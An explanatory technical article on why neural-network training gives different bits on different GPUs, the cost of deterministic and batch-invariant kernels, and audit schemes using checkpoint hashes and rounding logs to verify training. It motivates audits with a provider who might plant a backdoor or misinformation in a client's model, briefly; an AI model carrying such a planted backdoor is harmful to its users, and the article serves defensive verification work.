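# Reproducing AI training bit for bit on different accelerators: rounding control, its cost, and the tampering it can reveal

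## Why the same training run gives different numbers on different chips

Training a neural network repeats one procedure many thousands of times. A program runs a batch of examples through the network, measures the error, works out how much each of the network's adjustable numbers (its weights) contributed to that error, and shifts every weight slightly. Nearly all of this work is multiplication and addition. Developers run it on accelerators, chips that do such arithmetic in parallel, most often NVIDIA's graphics processing units (GPUs). Repeating the run on a different model of GPU generally produces different final weights, even with the same data, code, starting weights and random-number seed.

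The failure to reproduce a run exactly matters when one party has to check another's work. Srivastava, Arora and Boneh (2024), in *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism*, describe an education start-up that pays a service provider to adapt a large language model to its own data. The provider could add data that spreads misinformation, plant a backdoor (behaviour that only certain prompts set off), or cut the training short to save money. A suspicious client can ask an auditor to repeat the declared training steps on the auditor's own machine and compare the results. Srivastava and colleagues repeated training runs on three types of NVIDIA GPU, with the same software version, the same seed and the library settings that force deterministic operations. Runs on the same type of GPU matched exactly, but each type produced a different model. An auditor using a different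 type of GPU will therefore get different weights even if the provider was honest, so a mismatch alone is not evidence of tampering.

### Floating-point numbers and their rounding

A computer gives each number a fixed count of bits, so it can represent only some of the real numbers exactly. The usual scheme, which the IEEE 754 standard lays down, is floating point. A floating-point number has three parts, as Badash, Boneh and colleagues (2026), in *Hawkeye*, set out: a sign bit s, an exponent e that gives the scale, and a mantissa that holds the significant digits. If the mantissa has p bits and these bits spell the integer m, an ordinary number has the value

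(−1)^s × 2^(e − bias) × (1 + m/2^p)

where the bias is a constant of the format (15 for FP16, 127 for FP32) that allows negative powers of two. Between 2^k and 2^(k+1) the representable numbers lie at equal distances of 2^(k − p). This distance is the grid spacing, and it doubles at every power of two.

| Format | Exponent bits | Mantissa bits | Grid spacing between 1 and 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FP64 | 11 | 52 | about 2.2 × 10^−16 |
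| FP32 | 8 | 23 | about 1.2 × 10^−7 |
| FP16 | 5 | 10 | about 0.00098 |
| BF16 | 8 | 7 | about 0.0078 |
| FP8 (E4M3) | 4 | 3 | 0.125 |
| FP8 (E5M2) | 5 | 2 | 0.25 |

BF16 has more range than FP16 but less precision. It reaches about 3.4 × 10^38, as FP32 does, while FP16 stops at 65,504. The two 8-bit variants, which *Monotonicity of Multi-Term Floating-Point Adders* (2023) lists for NVIDIA's H100, differ in the same way, with one offering more range and the other more precision.

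When the exact result of an operation falls between two grid points, the chip has to return one of them. By default it returns the nearer one or, in a tie, the one whose last mantissa bit is 0. A single addition is then off by at most half a grid spacing. Rhyner, Gao and colleagues (2026) write this in *CertiSum* as fl(a + b) = (a + b)(1 + δ), where |δ| never exceeds a constant of the format (2^−11 in FP16, or about 0.05%). Each addition is predictable by itself, but in a sum of three or more terms, the error of each rounding depends on which intermediate sum the chip has formed.

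Floating-point addition is not associative, so the result of a sum can depend on how its terms are grouped. Badash and colleagues give an example in FP16, with a = 65504, b = −65504 and c = 1. Grouped as (a + b) + c, the first addition gives exactly 0 and the second gives 1. Grouped as a + (b + c), the first addition should give −65503, but FP16 numbers of that size are 32 apart, so the chip rounds the result to −65504. Adding a then gives 0. The same thing happens in wider formats when the terms differ more in size. *Reproducible LoRA Inference Through Deterministic Split-K Reduction* (2026) gets the same two answers from 10^30, −10^30 and 1. These are extreme cases, and in ordinary sums a change of grouping tends to change the last bit or two.

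### Where two chips part ways

A GPU divides a matrix multiplication among its streaming multiprocessors (SMs), which are parallel compute units. Each entry of the result is often the sum of several thousand products, and for some matrix shapes the GPU splits a single sum into pieces and adds the partial results at the end. The number of pieces depends on the kernel, the program that carries out an operation such as matrix multiplication on an accelerator. Kernels often set this number to keep all the SMs busy, and the A100 has 108 active SMs while the H100 has 132 (Cankaya, 2026, *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*). If one chip splits a sum of 4,096 terms into four partial sums of 1,024 and the other splits it into eight of 512, the accumulation order differs and the chips round different intermediate sums, so the last bits of the result may differ.

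In some kernels, the order of additions can change between runs even on the same chip. Each group of threads adds its partial result to a shared total as soon as it finishes (an atomic addition), so the order depends on memory delays, clock frequency and even heat. In experiments on inference, the running of a finished model, Cankaya traced all the genuine run-to-run variation to atomic additions in certain kernels for integer-compressed models. Training is more exposed to this kind of variation. Rhyner and colleagues report that atomic additions are common in the backward pass of attention, the operation a language model uses to relate the words of a text to one another.

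Large runs add another source of variation because they spread one model's training over many GPUs. Under data parallelism, each GPU processes a share of the batch, and the GPUs then sum their gradients (the directions in which to move the weights). Under tensor parallelism, several GPUs share a single matrix multiplication. Changing the number of GPUs changes how these sums are split. The order in which the communication library combines the pieces also depends on the message size, the number of GPUs and the network layout. Rhyner and colleagues ran Qwen3-8B-Base, an open language model with 8 billion parameters, on four GPUs instead of two with all else equal, and some of its next-word predictions differed before training began. In MXFP4, a 4-bit format, 18 times as many predictions changed as in BF16, so lower-precision formats seem to make the problem worse.

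Software can also change the order of addition. Tuning programs choose among kernels partly by timing them. At a lower level, according to *Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core* (2026), the vendor's assembler may regroup a sum that it classifies as safe to regroup, and a driver update can change the bits of an unchanged program's results.

Fixing the accumulation order would still not make all chips agree, because they also differ in how they perform single operations. To compute a × b + c, for example, a chip can multiply, round, add and round again, or it can use a fused multiply-add, which rounds only once. Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026) explain in *OPEN-1B* that compilers choose between the two on their own and choose differently for different hardware. The results can differ in the last place, and when the terms nearly cancel, that last place may be all that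 remains. Take a = b = 1 + 2^−10 and c = −(1 + 2^−9), all exact in FP16. The true product is 1 + 2^−9 + 2^−20. Separate operations round away the 2^−20 and return 0, while the fused operation returns 2^−20.

Chips also differ in how they handle numbers as small as that remainder. The smallest positive normal number in FP16 is 2^−14, and the format fills the gap between it and zero with subnormal numbers, which have fewer significant bits. Some chips compute with subnormals, but others treat them as zero because they are slow to process, which would turn the 2^−20 above back into 0. Donaghy and colleagues report that Apple's GPUs discard subnormals, while CPUs and NVIDIA's GPUs keep them by default.

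The tensor cores, which multiply matrices on NVIDIA's GPUs, follow rounding rules that NVIDIA documents only in part and that vary between generations. Badash and colleagues computed the dot product of the FP16 vectors (65504, 1, −65504, 1) and (1, 0.001, 1, 0.001), which should be about 0.002. An A100 returned 0.0020 and an L40S returned 0. Rhyner and colleagues point out that the specification of MXFP4, an industry standard, defines the encoding and the mathematical value of a product but leaves precision, rounding and order during accumulation to the manufacturer, so two chips can both comply and still return different bits. Special units compute exponentials and square roots using tables of approximate values that are particular to each architecture. Cankaya measured deviations of up to two units in the last place from the correctly rounded result.

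Random numbers can also make runs differ, independently of rounding. Training uses them to set the initial weights, shuffle the data and apply dropout, which sets randomly chosen values to zero. Srivastava and colleagues gave PyTorch, a common software library for machine learning, the same seed on five GPU types (T40, RTX 2080 Ti, V100, A40 and A100) and generated arrays of random integers. The arrays were identical only up to a length of 40,960 elements. At 40,961 the T40's array differed from the others, and at 69,633 the RTX 2080 Ti's did too. They attribute this to PyTorch generating long arrays in parallel, and they fixed it by generating at most 40,960 elements at a time and joining the pieces. Across vendors, the sequences differ from the start. Donaghy and colleagues note that a single seed yields different random numbers on Apple's GPUs, on NVIDIA's GPUs and on ordinary processors.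 When two runs drop different values, their results diverge immediately and by far more than the last bit.

### Deterministic and bitwise reproducible

Donaghy and colleagues distinguish between "deterministic" and "bitwise reproducible", which are often used interchangeably. A computation is deterministic if it returns the same bits every time on the same machine with the same software and settings. It is bitwise reproducible if it returns the same bits on different hardware, for instance on two models of GPU, or on a GPU and an ordinary processor. The "deterministic mode" of most machine-learning libraries provides only determinism, which explains why Srivastava and colleagues got different results on three types of GPU with that mode switched on.

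Outputs can match bit for bit even when the machines differ in some ways. Cankaya rented A100 cards from two cloud companies, in two different physical mountings, and found identical outputs. The bits stayed the same as long as the GPU model, software versions, number format, kernels, batch size and degree of tensor parallelism did. An auditor who can obtain the GPU model the trainer used is therefore in a much better position than one who cannot, although these experiments covered inference, not training.

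NVIDIA guarantees the same bits on every run of cuBLAS, its library for matrix arithmetic, only within one version of the software and only on GPUs with the same architecture and the same number of SMs, according to the manual as quoted by a user in the developer forum thread *cublasSgemm produces non-trivially different results in CUDA 9.1 vs CUDA 8.0*. NVIDIA also warns elsewhere in its documentation that identical calls with identical inputs may give different bits on different architectures. For sums over an array, NVIDIA now offers three settings, described in a developer post on its CUDA Core Compute Libraries. The first guarantees nothing and permits atomic additions. The second, the default, adds in a fixed tree, so it gives the same result each time on one GPU. The third gives the same sum on different GPUs, but it doesn't cover matrix multiplication, so it cannot by itself make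 a training run reproducible.

### From one bit to a different model

*UE5M3 FP4 Block Scaling for Stable Language Model Pretraining* (2026) reports a tensor-core multiplication of 4-bit numbers that returned 0.1630859375, while a software version with the same inputs returned 0.162109375. The two results are adjacent BF16 values that differ only in the last bit.

Suppose two honest parties hold these two values at the same point of the same training step. The next layer of the network uses the value in the weighted sums that produce its outputs, so a whole row of outputs can shift. When the chip converts the sums to a coarser format, most small differences vanish, but a few grow several thousandfold. Srivastava and colleagues show both cases. When they add 0.1, −0.1 and 0.2 in two orders, the FP32 results differ but convert to the same FP16 number. With 10.02, 13.162813186645508 and 0.2,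 the two FP32 results differ by a few millionths at most, but they lie so close to the midpoint between two FP16 numbers that one converts to 23.390625 and the other to 23.375.

The surviving differences reach the end of the network and change the measured error. The backward pass then computes each weight's gradient by multiplying the weight's input from the forward pass by an error signal propagated backward, and summing these products over the batch. Both factors may now differ between the two parties. The optimizer, the rule that updates the weights, subtracts a small multiple of the gradient, so the parties finish the step with slightly different weights. In the next step, even operations that both chips round identically receive different inputs.

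A little algebra shows why later steps do not repair the damage. Let δ_t be the difference between the two parties' weights after t steps of plain gradient descent with step size η. To a first approximation

δ_(t+1) ≈ (I − ηH) δ_t + ε_t

where I is the identity matrix, H is the matrix of second derivatives of the error with respect to the weights, and ε_t is the fresh rounding difference of step t. In directions where the error surface curves downwards, H has a negative eigenvalue, the factor in front of δ_t exceeds 1, and old differences grow. In other directions they may shrink, but ε_t supplies new ones at every step.

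Srivastava and colleagues observed this divergence when they trained ResNet-50, an image classifier with 23 million parameters, and fine-tuned GPT-2, a language model with 117 million. In both cases, the distance between the weights on different GPUs grew during training. The drift was small compared with the effect of reordering the training data. Over ten pairs of models, the average distance between weights was 1.1 when only the GPU differed and 133.2 when the data order differed. The models can have similar accuracy but disagree on individual predictions. These differences matter little to a client who only wants a good model, but they prevent an auditor from checking the training run by comparing bits.

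### The audit and the search for the first disputed step

These differences obstruct an audit between parties who do not trust each other. Srivastava and colleagues adapt the audit from a scheme that Teutsch and Reitwießner devised for blockchains. The trainer runs the training and claims to have followed the client's recipe. The auditor replays the training on the client's behalf, which requires the data, model architecture, training settings and randomness that the trainer used. If the two disagree, a judge who may have only modest computing power decides between them.

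Every k steps, the trainer saves a checkpoint hash, a 32-byte fingerprint of the weights computed with the standard function SHA-256. Changing one bit of the weights gives a completely different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to find other weights with the same hash. Hashing is also fast. *Verde* (Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues, 2025) reports that on an Apple M3 chip it took around 2.5 seconds for a Llama language model with 1 billion parameters and about 15 seconds for one with 8 billion, in FP32 and including the optimizer's stored values.

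The trainer arranges the checkpoint hashes as the leaves of a Merkle tree. Every node above them is the hash of its two children, up to a single root. Publishing the root commits the trainer to the whole history, since changing any checkpoint later would change the root.

The auditor replays the run, builds a second tree in the same way and compares the roots. If the roots match, every checkpoint matches. If they differ, the auditor and the trainer compare their left-hand children. The first disagreement is in the left half of the run if those children differ, and in the right half if they match. They repeat this at each level down to the leaves, which takes ten rounds for 1,024 checkpoints. The search ends at two neighbouring checkpoints, i and i + 1, where they agree on i but not on i + 1. If the trainer refuses to reveal a node within the time allowed, it fails the audit.

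Such a pair must exist. Arun and colleagues take the reasoning from earlier work by Canetti and others on delegated computation. If two parties begin in the same state and end in different ones, there must be a first step where their states diverge, and at least one of them executed that step wrongly. The judge therefore only needs to start from the agreed checkpoint i, run the few steps to i + 1 and compare the resulting hash with each party's. This lets a judge without enough compute for the whole run settle the dispute.

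Instead of using binary search to find the disputed step, Arun and colleagues have the parties record fewer than 100 checkpoints and send all the hashes in one round. Both parties then rerun the first disputed interval with finer checkpoints, and repeat this until the interval is a single step. They repeat less than 6% of the training with 20 checkpoints at each level and less than 1.1% with 100, but using 100 increases the stored weights of an 8-billion-parameter model from a few hundred gigabytes to a few terabytes.

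All of this assumes that honest parties compute identical weights. If the trainer uses an A100 and the auditor an H100, their hashes will very likely differ by the first checkpoint after the start. The search then points to the opening steps of the run, even though nobody did anything wrong, and a judge with a third type of GPU may well get a hash that matches neither party's. Srivastava and colleagues conclude that hardware differences would make the game fail every time. The auditor could instead accept any weights close enough to the trainer's, but researchers have already forged training records that pass such comparisons.

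## Kernels that repeat exactly on one type of chip

If the auditor rents the same type of GPU the trainer used, both machines round each operation the same way, but the order of additions must still be fixed. A deterministic kernel fixes it by avoiding atomic additions, whose order depends on timing. If the software also picks the same kernels every time, instead of timing several candidates and choosing the fastest, the whole computation repeats bit for bit.

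PyTorch's deterministic mode replaces operations with deterministic versions and stops with an error if an operation has no such version, according to *Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core*. Results are guaranteed to repeat only within the same PyTorch release and on the same platform.

### Removing the atomic additions

In *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a 2025 post for the AI company Thinking Machines Lab, Horace He explained that little of a language model's computation needs atomic additions. Suppose 100 cores of a GPU each hold one number and the kernel has to produce the total. A deterministic kernel can form five sums of 20 numbers in parallel and then add the five results in a fixed order. It can also have the cores add their numbers one at a time in a fixed order. Often neither method is necessary, because a large batch contains enough independent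 sums for each core to compute whole sums by itself.

These methods barely slow most operations. The forward pass of a language model usually contains no atomic additions. Thinking Machines Lab multiplied the same two BF16 matrices 1,000 times on a GPU and got the same bits every time. Cankaya's experiments with vLLM, a widely used program for running language models, also suggest that results repeat, even without determinism settings.

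### What changes with the batch

Hosted language models can give different answers to the same prompt, even when they always pick the most probable next word. Thinking Machines Lab traced this to batching, in which a server processes many users' requests together. The batch size depends on how busy the server is, and many kernels use it to decide how to divide their sums, so one user's result depends on how many others are using the server.

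*CORUN* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a kernel that adds rows of four numbers, a + b + c + d, on two compute units. If the batch holds one row, the kernel splits the row so that both units have work, and computes (a + b) + (c + d). If the batch holds four rows, each unit can take whole rows, and the kernel computes ((a + b) + c) + d.

In FP16, representable numbers between 2048 and 4096 are 2 apart. Suppose a = 2048 and b = c = d = 1. Without the split, 2048 + 1 is a tie, which the chip rounds down to 2048. The next two additions round the same way, so the result is 2048. With the split, the first pair gives 2048 and the second gives 2, so the total is 2050. Most kernels accumulate in FP32, where the same thing happens with a = 16,777,216.

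Both calculations are deterministic, since repeating either with the same batch gives the same bits. A batch-invariant kernel has to meet a stricter condition. Write F_n(X)_i for the result that the kernel F returns for the i-th input of a batch X of size n. Zhao and colleagues call F batch-invariant if

x_i = x'_j implies F_n(X)_i = F_m(X')_j for all n, m, i and j.

An input must therefore produce the same bits in any batch and at any position within the batch. The kernel above would meet this requirement if it always split the row or never split it, but either rule is slower for some batch sizes.

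The batch can affect the computation enough to change a model's answers. In *DETENT*, Xin, Feng and colleagues (2026) gave 1,319 school mathematics problems to Qwen3-30B-A3B, an open language model, using the serving program SGLang. Changing only the load on the server changed the final answer on 33 problems.

This problem affects pretraining less because the recipe fixes the content of every batch. An auditor who uses the same batches, the same number of GPUs and the same division of work needs only deterministic kernels. Batch invariance becomes useful when the auditor has fewer GPUs and must process each batch in smaller pieces, but it solves only part of the problem, because the gradient of a weight is a sum over the whole batch and splitting the batch regroups that sum. Batch invariance matters more in reinforcement learning, where the model learns from text it generates and the generating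 program forms its batches as it runs.

### Normalization, matrix multiplication and attention

Operations that treat each number separately are batch-invariant in PyTorch. On a single GPU, that leaves three operations that add numbers up.

The simplest is RMSNorm, which rescales a row of n numbers so that their typical size is 1:

y_i = w_i x_i / √((x_1² + … + x_n²) / n)

where the w_i are learned weights. If each core takes a whole row, the order of the sum does not depend on the number of rows. When there are fewer rows than cores, some cores sit idle, and an ordinary kernel would split the rows among them. Thinking Machines Lab suggests accepting the idle cores, since small batches finish quickly anyway, or using one way of splitting for every batch size.

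In matrix multiplication, kernels divide the result into rectangular tiles and assign each tile to one streaming multiprocessor (SM). A result of 1,024 by 1,024 entries makes 64 tiles of 128 by 128, too few to occupy half of an H100's SMs. Libraries therefore split each entry's sum among several SMs, a method called split-K. Whether they do so depends partly on the batch size. A related method, stream-K, splits different tiles in different ways, so even moving a row within the same batch can change its result. A batch-invariant kernel does not use split-K and keeps one tile size.

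The third operation, attention, compares a word's query vector with the key vectors of the words before it. This gives a score s_j for each earlier word, and the output is an average of their value vectors v_j:

o = (Σ_j exp(s_j) v_j) / (Σ_j exp(s_j))

Kernels work through the words in blocks. To keep the exponentials from overflowing, they subtract the largest score so far, m, from each score. When a later block contains a larger score, they multiply the running sums by exp(m_old − m_new). Rhyner and colleagues point out that the bits of the result therefore depend on where the blocks begin and end.

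While a model generates text, each request contributes only one new query at a time, so kernels split the list of earlier words to keep the GPU busy. Kernels usually choose the number of pieces based on the batch. Thinking Machines Lab instead fixes the size of each piece. With pieces of 512, a text of 2,000 words always divides into three pieces of 512 and one of 464, whatever else is in the batch.

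mbgsec's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), a commentary on the post, quotes its timings for one workload: 26 seconds with the default kernels, 55 seconds with the first batch-invariant version, and 42 seconds after an improvement to attention. Running time thus rose by a factor of 1.6 to 2.1.

New kernels can easily bring the problem back. *God Does Not Play Dice* (Bao, Wang and Chen, 2026) examined published kernels that AI agents had written and found that 19 of the 83 to which batch invariance applies violated it. The usual test does not catch this fault because it only checks that a kernel's output is within a tolerance of a reference.

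### The price in inference

In *LLM-42* (2026), Gond, Kamath and colleagues measured how much one request for a repeatable answer slows the other requests on a server. SGLang produced 845 tokens (words or word fragments) per second with ten requests in the batch and 931 with eleven. When the eleventh request required determinism, the whole batch had to use batch-invariant kernels, and throughput fell by 56%, to about 415 tokens per second. Matrix multiplication accounts for much of the loss. NVIDIA's cuBLAS reached 527 trillion operations per second on their GPU, against 194 trillion for the batch-invariant kernel from Thinking Machines Lab, which used neither split-K nor some newer features of the hardware.

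These figures describe particular kernels, and later work has reduced the overhead considerably. Gond and colleagues keep the fast kernels, which are usually position-invariant, meaning that an input gives the same bits at any position in a batch of fixed size. Their system, LLM-42, generates text normally and then recomputes a stretch of recent tokens in a batch of fixed size. If a token differs, the system discards everything from that token on and continues from the last match. Recomputing known tokens is fast because the GPU can process many at once. For more than half of the requests, the system never had to discard any tokens.

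Zhao and colleagues use the same property in CoRun but avoid the repeated work. Their system processes each prompt alone, so no other request can influence it. It then generates text for all requests together in a batch of constant size, filling empty places with dummy entries. One generation step for 32 requests took 19.4 milliseconds with standard kernels, 32.6 with CoRun (68% longer) and 88.4 with batch-invariant kernels. Over all their tests, CoRun's throughput was 15% to 324% higher than that of batch-invariant serving.

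Tree-based invariant kernels (TBIK) also allow the number of GPUs under tensor parallelism to change. They add partial results in one fixed tree, whether the additions take place within a GPU or between GPUs. With eight partial sums, the tree is

((p_1 + p_2) + (p_3 + p_4)) + ((p_5 + p_6) + (p_7 + p_8)).

Two GPUs can each compute one half of the tree, or four GPUs can each compute one pair. Both arrangements perform the same additions and produce the same bits, which would help an auditor whose machine is smaller than the trainer's. Rhyner and colleagues report an overhead of 22% to 63% over non-deterministic execution.

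Detent has the lowest overhead among the batch-invariant systems. Xin and colleagues built it on the observation that many fast kernels are already batch-invariant. The batch affects the result only because the serving program uses it to choose kernels and their settings. Detent represents this choice as a network of intermediate values and finds the smallest set that, once fixed, cuts every path from the batch to the choice. For Llama-3.1-70B, fixing six values was enough, three for attention and three for communication between GPUs. Detent then tunes the fixed values for the expected traffic.

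On four H100s, Detent took 1.04 to 1.17 times as long per output token as the same serving program with standard settings. The existing deterministic modes of vLLM and SGLang took 1.67 to 10.3 times as long. The upper end of that range overstates how much the arithmetic slows serving, because it comes from a test in which requests arrived faster than the deterministic mode could handle them, so the queue kept growing. When Xin and colleagues gave each system a load it could handle, the two deterministic modes they retested still took 2.0 to 2.3 times as long as Detent. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes the SGLang mode, which builds on Thinking Machines Lab's work.

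Detent also depends on stable traffic. With values tuned for short conversations, one model took 4.17 times as long on long documents as it did with the right values. The measurements of LLM-42, CoRun and TBIK cover only inference, as do Detent's serving figures.

### The backward pass and large training runs

Training adds the backward pass, where atomic additions are common. In attention, let D_ij be the gradient of the score between query q_i and key k_j. Leaving out a constant factor, the gradients of the queries and keys are

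dq_i = Σ_j D_ij k_j and dk_j = Σ_i D_ij q_i.

If each group of threads handles one block of keys, it can compute the gradients of those keys by itself. But the gradient of a query needs a contribution from every block of keys, and fast kernels combine these with atomic additions. According to Thinking Machines Lab, this gradient computation is the only common operation in language models that becomes much slower without atomic additions. A widely used alternative avoids them by recomputing some intermediate values, which requires 40% more arithmetic.

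Setting up a deterministic training run therefore includes choosing the attention kernel. *Reproducibility*, vLLM's guide to reinforcement learning with NVIDIA's training library Megatron-LM, tells users to remove the fast attention kernel FlashAttention 3 before they turn on deterministic mode. They must also forbid non-deterministic algorithms elsewhere, fix cuBLAS's working memory, and fix how GPUs combine their results.

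NVIDIA described deterministic pretraining with Megatron Core, part of the same library, in a technical post of October 2026. Rhyner and colleagues cite an overhead of 2% over non-deterministic training, for runs in 8-bit and 4-bit formats. A run repeats exactly only if its layout stays the same, so an auditor would need the same type and number of GPUs and the same division of work, at least for the steps under audit.

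The 2% may not hold for other software and chips. On AMD's MI350X, Rhyner and colleagues' 4-bit training method ran up to 1.24 times as fast as ordinary BF16 training and up to 1.70 times as fast as deterministic BF16 training. If both figures come from the same model and input size, determinism lengthened the BF16 training step by about 37%.

Developers also have their own reasons to want exact repetition. In reinforcement learning, one program generates text and another computes the probability the model assigns to each token. If the two programs round differently, the model learns from slightly wrong probabilities. vLLM (2025) showed the two programs matching exactly while training Qwen3 1.7B, a small language model. Xin and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter model and found that the two programs matched on only 1.0% to 47.7% of tokens with standard software, depending on the step,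 and on all tokens with Detent.

In another test, with a model of 1.5 billion parameters, the average reward under standard software fell from 0.733 at step 299 to 0.436 at step 500. With Detent, it rose to 0.843 by step 600, and training took 1.18 times as long per token. The test shows that rounding differences can decide the outcome of training, but not how often exact matching prevents a collapse, because it used a recipe already known to collapse. *Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core* reports that DeepSeek has made the whole training system of its V4 model deterministic and batch-invariant.

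EasyScale, a training system that Li and colleagues published in 2023, lets the number of data-parallel GPUs change during a run. Its overhead is below 1% when all GPUs are the same type. For convolutional networks, a common design for image recognition, Rhyner and colleagues cite an overhead of 236% when training moves between GPU types, which makes the run take 3.36 times as long. This is probably because the fastest kernels differ between chips, so a run that has to match on several chips must use slower kernels common to all of them. *Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core* gives a similar example for CPUs, where Intel warns that fixing the instruction set its oneMKL library uses can more than halve the library's speed.

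### Does a whole fleet have to stand still?

A developer could object that keeping runs exactly repeatable is a larger burden than the overhead of a single run. Since a software update can change the bits, the developer would have to freeze the software on thousands of GPUs or test it again after every update. In *OpGuard*, Zhou, Zhao and colleagues describe training runs that last for weeks on software that changes rapidly. Megacpp's *Determinism and bit-exact runs* describes keeping exactly repeatable runs small and separate, while the main training runs use faster settings under which the order of addition can vary.

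The table shows which changes each method tolerates.

| Method | Bits stay the same if this changes | Tested in | Reported cost and baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Batch-invariant kernels (Thinking Machines Lab) | Batch | Inference | 1.6–2.1 times the default running time |
| CoRun | Batch | Inference | 1.68 times the standard time for one generation step |
| TBIK | Batch, tensor parallelism | Inference | 22–63% over non-deterministic execution |
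| Detent | Batch | Inference, reinforcement learning | 1.04–1.17 times the standard serving time per token |
| Megatron Core | Nothing | Pretraining | 2% over non-deterministic training |
| EasyScale | Number of GPUs under data parallelism | Training | Under 1% on one GPU type, 236% across types |

The objection is right that none of these methods guarantees the same bits after a software update. Freezing the software can also mean missing large speedups. Xin and colleagues found that SGLang's deterministic mode ran 1.76 times as fast in a newer version as in an older one. A company that had frozen the older version would have missed that gain, which is far larger than the 2% overhead for Megatron Core.

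Retesting by hand after each update is hard because it is not clear from the source code which kernels agree. Xin and colleagues found 18 configurations of one kernel that gave identical bits, while two configurations of another disagreed on 31 of 32 outputs. Measuring every configuration of a single attention kernel would have taken 4.8 days on four GPUs. Their automatic analysis took about three minutes for that kernel, and tuning took another 10 to 19 minutes for each kind of traffic. These times suggest that automation can make much of the work fast, although Detent's users still have to supply batch-invariant kernels.

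The trainer can also update its fleet's software at a checkpoint and still be audited, provided that it records which version produced each stretch of the run. The auditor then installs the recorded version to replay that stretch. This avoids most of the burden described in the objection, but the old software must remain available and the auditor must have the right type of GPU. Mixed GPU types are harder to accommodate. If a single run has to give the same bits on all of them, EasyScale's 236% is the more relevant figure, at least for convolutional networks.

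### The same order on a second chip

An auditor with a different type of GPU cannot rely on results that hold for only one type. Zhao and colleagues exclude hardware changes from CoRun's guarantee, and Xin and colleagues limit Detent's guarantee to one deployment. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (Cooper, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) reports that the same model, prompt and software give different outputs on different GPUs, even when the program always picks the most probable next word.

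Some of these differences arise because each chip uses its own kernels, and using the same order of operations on every chip would remove them. RepOps, the library behind Verde, does this. But Cankaya notes that each BF16 step of an A100 tensor core adds eight products to the running total. Software cannot control the rounding within that step, and this rounding differs between GPU generations.

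## Rounding to coarser precision and logging the ambiguous cases

Software cannot change how a chip rounds inside a single operation, but it can round the result again. If the second rounding is coarse enough, results that differ only in their last bits on two chips usually become the same number. Srivastava and colleagues built their method on this observation. The trainer and the auditor both compute in a higher precision than the client's model needs, for example FP64 for an FP32 model, and round after every layer. The trainer records which way it rounded in a rounding log, and the auditor uses the log to round the same way in the few cases where the two chips' results would otherwise still differ.

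The method works whatever causes the difference between chips. A different accumulation order, a fused multiply-add or a different table for exponentials usually changes only the last few bits of an FP64 result, and rounding to FP32 removes the last 29 of the 52 mantissa bits. Each chip can therefore keep its own kernels, but both parties still have to generate the same random numbers.

### Why rounding alone is not enough

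If the trainer and the auditor both round to one decimal place, 2.3412 from the trainer's chip and 2.3414 from the auditor's both become 2.3, and the difference disappears. But if the chips return 2.3499 and 2.3501, which also differ by 0.0002, the values fall on opposite sides of the midpoint 2.35. The trainer gets 2.3 and the auditor gets 2.4, so rounding has enlarged the difference to 0.1. If the next layer multiplies this number by 3, the trainer continues with 6.9 and the auditor with 7.2.

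The earlier sum of 10.02, 13.162813186645508 and 0.2 is one such case. In one order of addition, the FP32 result is exactly 23.3828125, the midpoint between two FP16 numbers, and the rule for ties rounds it down. In the other order, the result is one FP32 spacing higher, so it rounds up. FP16 numbers of this size are 8,192 FP32 spacings apart, so converting to FP16 makes the difference 8,192 times larger.

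A short calculation, which is not in the paper, gives a rough idea of how often two chips round apart. Let x be the trainer's value, y the auditor's value, δ the distance between them and e the grid spacing, with δ smaller than e. The midpoints where rounding switches from one grid point to the next are also e apart. If x is equally likely to lie anywhere between two midpoints, the chance that a midpoint falls between x and y is δ/e. Averaging over many values gives

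share of values that round apart ≈ mean divergence / grid spacing.

One FP32 spacing contains 2^29, or about 537 million, FP64 spacings. If two chips' results differ by ten FP64 spacings on average, about one value in 54 million rounds to a different FP32 value on each. In tests by Srivastava and colleagues, the auditor had to correct about 2 values in every hundred million for ResNet-50 and about 9 for GPT-2. By the same calculation, these rates correspond to mean divergences of about 11 and 48 FP64 spacings, which seems plausible for sums with hundreds or thousands of terms.

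Such cases are rare, but a training run with 100,000 steps and 100 million rounded values per step contains 10^13 rounded values. At a rate of one in 54 million, about 190,000 of them would round differently for the two parties, and the first can be enough to give the parties different weights. When the parties trained in FP64 and rounded to FP32 without a log, their models still diverged.

The expected share of ambiguous cases halves with each mantissa bit the parties drop. But to bring the expected number in this example below one, the grid spacing between 1 and 2 would have to exceed 0.02, which is coarser than BF16. The formula may overestimate the number of cases on coarse grids. Srivastava and colleagues needed no corrections after dropping five bits of the FP32 mantissa, although the formula predicts a little under one per step for ResNet-50 at that precision. Their result does not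 guarantee the same for a longer run or another pair of chips.

### What the trainer records and the auditor corrects

Before training, the trainer chooses how many bits, b, to round to. Rounding to b bits means rounding to the nearest FP32 number whose last 32 − b mantissa bits are all 0. With b = 32, this is ordinary rounding to FP32. With b = 26, the rounded values keep 17 of the 23 mantissa bits and are spaced 64 times as far apart as FP32 numbers.

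The trainer then runs each layer in FP64. A layer here is a unit of the PyTorch program, such as a convolution or a normalization, so the additions inside it can run in any order the chip uses. For each output x, the trainer finds the nearest grid point, rnd(x), and compares the distance between x and rnd(x) with a threshold t. It writes one of three entries in the log and passes only the rounded value to the next layer. The table gives the rules for choosing the entry and using it later.

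| Position of the trainer's value x | Entry in the log | What the auditor does with its own value |
|---|---|---|
| More than t above rnd(x) | 0 ("down") | If it has rounded up, takes the grid point below instead |
| More than t below rnd(x) | 2 ("up") | If it has rounded down, takes the grid point above instead |
| Within t of rnd(x) | 1 ("ignore") | Keeps its own rounding |

The grid spacing doubles at every power of two, so the threshold must double too. The trainer stores the threshold t for numbers between 1 and 2 and multiplies it by the largest power of two no greater than |x|.

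The trainer then handles the backward pass in the same way. It computes the gradient that each layer passes back to the previous layer, writes the log entries and rounds the gradient. Then it updates the weights. Before hashing a checkpoint, it converts the weights to the client's precision.

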